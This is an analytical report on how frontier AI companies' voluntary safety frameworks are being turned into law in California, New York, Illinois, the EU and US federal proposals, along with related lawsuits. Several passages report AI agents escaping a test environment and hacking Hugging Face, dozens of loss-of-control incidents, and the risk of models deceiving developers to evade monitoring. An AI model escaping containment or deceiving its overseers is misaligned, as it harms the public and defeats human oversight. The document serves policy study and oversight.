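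The best defence of the change is that Anthropic made it openly, before reaching the levels it thought it could not manage. If it had kept the promise and later found an excuse to ignore it, people would have had less reason to trust its other commitments. A pause by one company might also let a less careful one take the lead. Outsiders may also learn more from the Risk Reports than from the old policy, since a company can follow a list of safeguards without saying how much danger remains.

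A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before that point. Uncertainty about thresholds does not fully explain the decision. Under the old policy, Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, and it could have kept doing so. The change may also have weakened Anthropic's reason to want a law that would stop its rivals too.

Anthropic has nevertheless delayed a model without being obliged to. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.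 These decisions suggest that a company may slow down even after giving up a formal promise to do so. But Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, whereas its old policy would have required it to wait until the safeguards were ready.

### What if a rival is less careful?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their promises depend on what other companies did a year before Anthropic's rewrite. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

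The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that the company's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. The company can use this exception without waiting for a rival to release anything and without announcing that it is doing so.

OpenAI's version is easier for outsiders to check, but it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If that developer releases a model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI needs only slightly better ones to satisfy the comparison. The main protection is then OpenAI's own judgement about the overall risk.

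Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development.

The government responded with another voluntary agreement. On 29 September that year, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

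Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu notes that the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Outside evaluation would fill a gap that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments, provided the evaluators get enough access and can publish their findings.

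### A shared limit on capability

In late November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt the same limits instead of setting their own (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each company would promise not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Pachocki proposed basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, then

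perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model gives the next three pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of those probabilities is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

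On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise over time, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

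The proposal resembles the Seoul commitments, except that the companies would share their thresholds. But as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) dismissed it as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

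Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki's original idea on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out his three objections.

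First, loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal score for general ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

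His second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, even though the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to inspect the company's training methods and data.

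Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models would improve under such a limit. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models overall. If this held for the leading companies too, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly if companies moved more of their effort to the later stages of training.

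OpenAI's figures suggest the effect of a limit would vary over time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit slightly stricter than GPT-4's score would have done little to slow the company in that period. Since GPT-5.3, pretraining has improved quickly again, so a limit would have more effect now.

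Larsen and colleagues support a limit despite these problems because they think it would gain time and companies could improve the rule later. They worry more that better training methods would accumulate while the limit was in force, and that a company that left the agreement could use them all at once. They would therefore also restrict progress in training methods.

Kaplan would measure three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These cover more of the danger, but the companies would have to agree on the tests and let somebody else check the results. Larsen and colleagues would support a perplexity limit only if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and Pachocki's proposal did not name one.

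## How much of the AI safety frameworks is already law?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start later. In the EU, developers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Much of what companies promised at Seoul is therefore becoming binding, though they still write most of the rules themselves.

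### California's first attempt

California state senator Scott Wiener proposed much stricter rules in 2024. His bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of at least $100 million. Developers would have needed the ability to shut such a model down completely, including copies and modified versions. Companies that rented out the computing power would have had to check who their customers were. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine texts on frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the shutdown rule one of the bill's most controversial provisions and notes that it went well beyond anything EU negotiators had considered.

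AI companies fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also commissioned an expert report, which in June 2025 recommended more transparency, outside testing and whistleblower protection.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on that report and became milder as it moved through the legislature. Amendments removed independent audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Legislators had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million by September 2025, according to the California State Assembly. Anthropic supported the bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that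 Newsom signed it on 29 September and described it as a blueprint for other states.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only very large models, but SB 53 does too, so that objection cannot fully explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. SB 53 required far less of companies, which probably mattered more.

### How SB 53 works

In the opening findings of California's SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily "as an industry best practice" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But it found that not all of them gave the public enough information, so it made publication compulsory. The act took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

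Under the act, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" has trained or started to train such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must:

1. write a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally;
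2. publish the framework, though it may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security;
3. follow the framework;
4. review it at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
5. publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model, and disclose how far outsiders took part;
6. send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

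The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Employees who assess these risks may report violations to the attorney general, and the developer may not punish them for it. This protection could be essential to enforcement, since outsiders can rarely see whether a company is following its framework.

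"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

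Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

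Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one.

Suppose Alder, an invented AI developer, promises in its framework not to release a model that passes a certain biology test until it has installed filters for dangerous requests. If Alder releases the model without the filters, it breaks the law even if nobody is harmed. It also breaks the law if it tells the public that the filters are working when it knows they are not. But Alder can rewrite its framework to use a harder test and then release the model. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the act sets no standard for the justification.

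Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The act does not forbid such a change if the company publishes its reasons.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many companies the act covers. CSIS concludes that in practice it would reach only OpenAI and xAI, citing May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put only three models above 10²⁶ operations. The true number of companies is probably higher, since Anthropic already prepares separate compliance documents for SB 53.

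### New York adds a regulator

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. According to CSIS, an early version would have forbidden developers to deploy high-risk models in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed to use much of the Californian text but keep several of New York's provisions. She signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott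 and White, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's ten subjects almost word for word. It is stricter in places, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Penalties rise to $3 million after the first violation. But MultiState notes that the final act has no whistleblower protections.

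The biggest addition is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could add detail without passing another law. Large developers must pay for the office and file a disclosure statement with it before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement is closer to a registration than a safety licence, since it mainly covers who owns the company and whom to contact.

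People harmed by a breach of the New York act cannot sue under it, though they keep any existing legal rights. French campaigners would see this as a serious gap, because nearly all enforcement of France's vigilance act has come from private claimants.

### Illinois adds auditors

Illinois went furthest of the three states with AI safety laws. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it became the third when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk.

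The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to register with the state from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish and follow a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The framework requirements match California's, while the 72-hour reporting deadline and the penalties match New York's. The Act does protect whistleblowers, but like New York's law, it creates no private right to sue.

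### The EU has a voluntary code and a binding act

The EU AI Act gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models four extra duties. They must evaluate their models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

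The act is vague about how to meet these duties. The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A company can sign the Code or prove its compliance another way, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework that divides risks into tiers, and to justify the criteria they use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Before putting a model on the market, they complete a full risk assessment. If they find the risks unacceptable, they add safeguards and assess the model again. At least once a year, they check whether the framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it.

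Each update to a framework needs a log of what changed and why. The European Commission's AI Office receives the full text within five business days. The public gets a summary, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. SB 53 gives California officials no routine access to an unredacted framework, though companies must keep one for five years.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are not on the list. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

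Meta still has to obey the act. Signing the Code mainly changes how the Commission checks a company. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories do not get the kind of safe harbour the OECD warned about in supply chains, because under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the act.

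Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If Alder had a turnover of €10 billion, it could be fined up to €300 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California.

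How often the European Commission will use these powers is uncertain. It calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when those are not enough. Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the AI Office was likely to begin with problems common to all developers, such as safety and security. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

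Germany's supply-chain act lost much of its effect when the agency enforcing it lost staff, and the AI Office could have a similar problem. In a 2025 statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the chapter's drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years.

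### One promise in six texts

The promise to publish a safety framework has changed little since Seoul, but its legal force has changed a great deal.

| Text | What the developer does | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publishes a framework and explains any changes | Voluntary | None |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Adopts and publishes a safety protocol | Vetoed | Not applicable |
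| California SB 53 (2025) | Writes, publishes and follows a framework; justifies changes within 30 days | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (amended 2026) | The same, but "in detail" | Starts 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | The same as in California, with a yearly audit | Framework duty starts 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
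| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Adopts and follows a framework; gives the AI Office the full text and the public a summary | Voluntary way to comply with a binding act | €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the act |

### Outside audits came and went

Lawmakers have found it much harder to agree on outside checks by auditors and evaluators. Auditors examine whether a company has done what it said it would do, and evaluators test the model itself.

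SB 53 originally had no audit requirement. Legislators added one in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. It would have taken effect in 2030, a delay that a California State Assembly committee said would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow enough to meet demand. A similar requirement in New York met "fierce opposition", according to CSIS, and was also dropped. Instead of an audit, both laws require developers only to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, so a company could comply by disclosing that none were.

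SB 315 made yearly audits a legal requirement in Illinois. An earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), had proposed them.

| Text | Earlier position | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Independent audits from 2030 | No audit; disclose outsiders' involvement |
| New York RAISE Act | Outside audits | No audit; disclose outsiders' involvement |
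| Illinois | Yearly audits in a 2025 bill | Yearly audits from 2028 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Outside checks | Bill still pending in June 2026 |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | – | Disclosure only; bill still pending in June 2026 |
| EU | Outside evaluation optional under the AI Act | Required by the Code, with two exceptions |

The Illinois rules protect the auditor's independence fairly well. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Its report must describe any material failure to comply and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

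The rules have weaknesses too. A developer may restrict the auditor's note-taking or make the auditor read documents on site. The act guarantees state officials only a redacted copy of the report. More importantly, the auditor checks whether the company complies with the act and its own framework, so Alder could still receive a clean report if it set its thresholds so high that no model could reach them.

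The EU Code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate the model itself, unless they have already shown that it is as safe as a comparable model or cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes these exceptions and the access evaluators should get, including to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. Companies objected that the AI Act itself did not require outside evaluation. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired one of the drafting groups, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

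### Why did the lighter bills pass?

CSIS found that the state bills closest to existing industry practice became law, while the most burdensome failed. Bills also lost their most controversial provisions as they moved through the legislature. CSIS suggests that the final version of California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it. Governor Hochul's reported threat to replace the New York bill's text with California's fits this explanation.

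The pattern is based on only six state bills, three of which had passed by July 2026. But it also appears in how legislators amended individual bills. California and New York both removed audit requirements after companies objected, and New York removed its ban on deploying high-risk models.

Lawmakers did not arrive at similar rules independently. CSIS points out that many of the same companies, campaign groups and experts worked on several of the texts. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he helped write the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the California report and was a vice-chair of another EU drafting group. The similarity of the texts is therefore better evidence that safety frameworks were politically acceptable than that they work.

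This history partly supports both theories about voluntary commitments. Company frameworks gave legislators text to work from, and companies could not easily call it unworkable because they had written it. But the frameworks also seem to have limited what the first laws required.

Illinois is a partial exception. By the time it acted, large developers already had to obey California's law and prepare for New York's, so audits were the main new burden. Worries about AI had also grown in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Either development may have made the audit requirement easier to pass.

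### What developers still decide

California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have a framework, publish it and follow the version in force. The framework must address all the catastrophic risks that the law defines, including the risk of a model evading control. The EU Code adds other risks, such as large-scale manipulation.

Developers still set their own thresholds and choose their own safeguards. The state laws require them to describe how they define and assess the thresholds, but set no level of capability that every company must treat as dangerous. In Europe, companies also write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they have to justify them to a regulator that can demand more.

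This discretion matters more because the frameworks are not consistently strong. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, called the practices of every company it assessed weak or very weak. The best scored 34%, according to CSIS. A law that makes a company follow a weak framework may give the public little protection.

No state has written into law the most demanding Seoul promise, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds. California can penalise a company for breaking this promise if the company repeats it in the framework that state law requires, but the company is free to leave it out. CSIS notes that when Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, no authority could have forced it to do so. The EU has since gained the power to have a model withdrawn, but only from its own market.

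Of the three dimensions Abbott and colleagues use, obligation has increased most. Delegation has also increased, especially in the EU, and New York's new office and Illinois's auditors will add to it. Precision remains low on the questions that matter most for safety.

### The federal government

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, then dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous.

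An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Displacing state law with federal law (pre-emption) would normally require an act of Congress, which the White House recommended in March 2026. By its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. All three states also allow developers to meet some duties by following an equivalent federal rule, but Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits.

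Anthropic's Mythos model made the administration more willing to consider oversight. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order under which developers would release powerful models only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June 2026 was voluntary and lets companies give the government access to models before release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, reached new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government did use binding powers on 12 June, when an export control directive blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The directive restricted who could use the models but did not regulate how Anthropic managed their risks.

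In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act on 4 June. CSIS notes that the draft builds on the same elements as the state laws but would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years.

By early December, members of Congress had made three more proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws, and none has passed.

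The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months.

All three proposals would let the federal government stop a model even if the developer's own framework allowed its release. The state laws do not include this power.

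Enforcement had barely begun by early December 2026, because the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made an attack by its AI agents foreseeable.

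## Which conditions would let AI safety frameworks harden further?

No single set of conditions turned human rights due diligence into law. France legislated without a survey of company practice, while Swiss campaigners had a broad coalition and a majority of voters but got only a weak law. Eight conditions each helped in at least one case, and we can check whether they hold for AI. The ratings below are judgements, and some could change within months.

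| Condition | Example from supply chains | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed standard precise enough to copy | The UN Guiding Principles | Partly met: agreement on the process, none on the limits |
| Independent measurement, with a legal consequence fixed in advance | The German survey | Absent |
| A lasting coalition outside industry | French NGOs, unions and deputies | Partly met: well funded but new |
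| Companies that want their rivals bound | French companies after 2017 | Partly met: some also want a mild law |
| Courts that give promises weight | Vedanta, TotalEnergies | Partly met: several lawsuits, all at an early stage |
| A visible disaster or near miss | Rana Plaza | Met |
| A market that companies cannot leave | The EU | Met |
| A regulator able to check | Germany's BAFA, before the cuts | Partly met |

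### A shared process without shared limits

All nine texts that CSIS compared contain the same four duties: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks and reduce them. Only one of the nine, a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators, leaves out measures to protect a model from theft, so lawmakers have not simply copied what the industry offered.

The texts differ on which companies and models they cover, which risks count and how bad an outcome must be. The American bills define a catastrophe by deaths, with thresholds between 50 and 100, or by damage above $1 billion. The EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm.

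A legislature could copy the four duties into law now, and three states have more or less done so. But there is no agreed standard to copy on the hardest point, the level of ability at which every developer must stop. The Guiding Principles were flexible too, but they could rely on human rights treaties to define harm, while AI developers have no comparable treaty.

### A German-style test for frontier developers

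Germany's survey mattered because the governing parties had agreed beforehand that a bad result would lead to a law. Researchers have scored AI companies several times, but no government has promised to act if the scores are low.

Suppose a national parliament wanted to copy the German method in early 2027. It might adapt it like this.

| | Germany, 2020 | Frontier developers, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
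| Companies | 2,254 drawn at random from 7,396 | All 20 |
| Evidence | Questionnaires and public documents | Unredacted frameworks, test records and the models themselves |
| Who verifies | A consortium hired by the foreign ministry | A public body that chooses and pays outside evaluators |
| Pass mark | Half the companies | Every company, on every element |
| Date | 2020, nearly four years after the plan | Results by 31 December 2027 |
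| If the industry fails | A promised law with its content still open | A law that parliament has already passed starts on 1 April 2028 |

Twenty is the number of companies that have signed the Seoul commitments, by CSIS's count. Parliament would add any other developer whose model passes the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Each company would have to satisfy five elements:

1. **Thresholds.** Its framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with thresholds no looser than those in the act.
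2. **Testing.** Outside evaluators, repeating a selection of its tests, cannot draw out dangerous abilities that the company missed.
3. **Safeguards.** The protections it describes exist and hold up when evaluators attack them.
4. **Decisions.** Its records show that it applied its own rules before each release and before using a new model internally.
5. **Reporting.** Its public statements match what the evaluators saw, including the number of serious incidents.

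The first element is the weak point of the design, because parliament would have to write thresholds that nobody has agreed on. It could start from a threshold that a company has already published, such as Anthropic's for chemical and biological weapons. The criteria would also need to specify what evidence counts, or evaluators would disagree, as the researchers who scored the White House commitments sometimes did.

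Germany used a sample because nobody could review all 7,396 companies. With 20 AI developers, sampling would save little work and could miss the company that matters. If the evaluators drew five at random, any given developer would have a 75% chance of not being examined. Relying on voluntary replies would be worse, because at the German response rate of 20%, four developers would answer, and they would probably be the careful ones.

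The pass mark has to change as well. Suppose 19 developers score 90 out of 100 and the last one scores 10. The average is

(19 × 90 + 10) / 20 = 86,

and 95% of the companies pass, so the industry looks excellent by either measure. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that each careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, while the careless one has a 5% chance. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

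1 − 0.999¹⁹ × 0.95 ≈ 6.8%.

If all 20 companies were careful, the risk would be 2.0%. One careless company more than triples that risk while lowering the average score by four points. Under a 50% target like Germany's, up to ten companies could be that careless and the industry would still pass.

A rule that requires every company to pass creates a different problem. Assessing twenty companies on five elements takes 100 separate judgements. If evaluators wrongly fail a sound company on 1% of them, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Parliament would not want to impose a law on a whole industry because of one mistake, so a second team should re-examine every failure. This would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 1% if the two teams' mistakes were independent, but it would also give a careless developer a second chance to pass wrongly.

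A company that fails both reviews would then have 90 days to fix the problem. If it did not, the law would take effect for all developers. They would need a regulator's approval before releasing their most capable models or using them widely inside the company, and the regulator could order them to stop. Parliament should pass this part at the same time as the test. Germany promised only "a law", and the one it passed covered less of the supply chain than the voluntary plan. A later parliament could still repeal the law before it takes effect, and the EU cut back its directive before any company had to comply.

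Based on the published evidence, developers would fail this test today. Five of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed in December 2025 did not address drawing out a model's full abilities.

### California sues OpenAI

Courts can act before a parliament sets a legal test. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody died, but prosecutors, regulators and candidates for office could now point to a near miss that the public could understand.

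On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) sets out the two legal theories. The first relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Marc Kasky used the same law against Nike. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices. The complaint alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

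The second theory is public nuisance, an old doctrine about interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta says OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

California wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices. It also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The orders probably matter more than the money, however a judge counts the violations. If each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $265,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the judge instead counted each person the company misled.

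OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The claim about misleading statements looks safer than the nuisance claim, because courts have long experience of comparing what a company said with what it did. To accept the nuisance claim, a judge would have to treat the development of a technology as a danger to the public and decide what would make it safe enough.

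### The suit against five developers

Four days before Bonta filed his case, four nonprofits filed a much more ambitious one in the same court. Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

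They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. Their complaint calls five practices unlawful, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in general;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
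- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

When Nike was sued, any member of the public could bring a case under this law. Since California voters changed it in 2004, a private claimant must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats these models pose. No court had ruled on the case by 13 November, and no defendant had filed a response.

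Like the opponents of Vedanta and TotalEnergies, the claimants use the companies' own words, but they mostly cite warnings rather than promises. The complaint cites Dario Amodei's estimate that AI's future has about a one in four chance of going "really, really badly". If such remarks help to win cases, executives may stop making them, and the public would lose a useful source of information. Kasky's lawsuit had a similar effect on Nike.

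The request for a general halt will be hard to win. California's legislature considered the dangers of frontier models in 2025 and chose to require frameworks and disclosure. A judge may be reluctant to impose a ban that legislators did not. The Dutch appeal court found that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but would not specify by how much. An American judge could similarly accept that developers must take care without deciding which models they may train.

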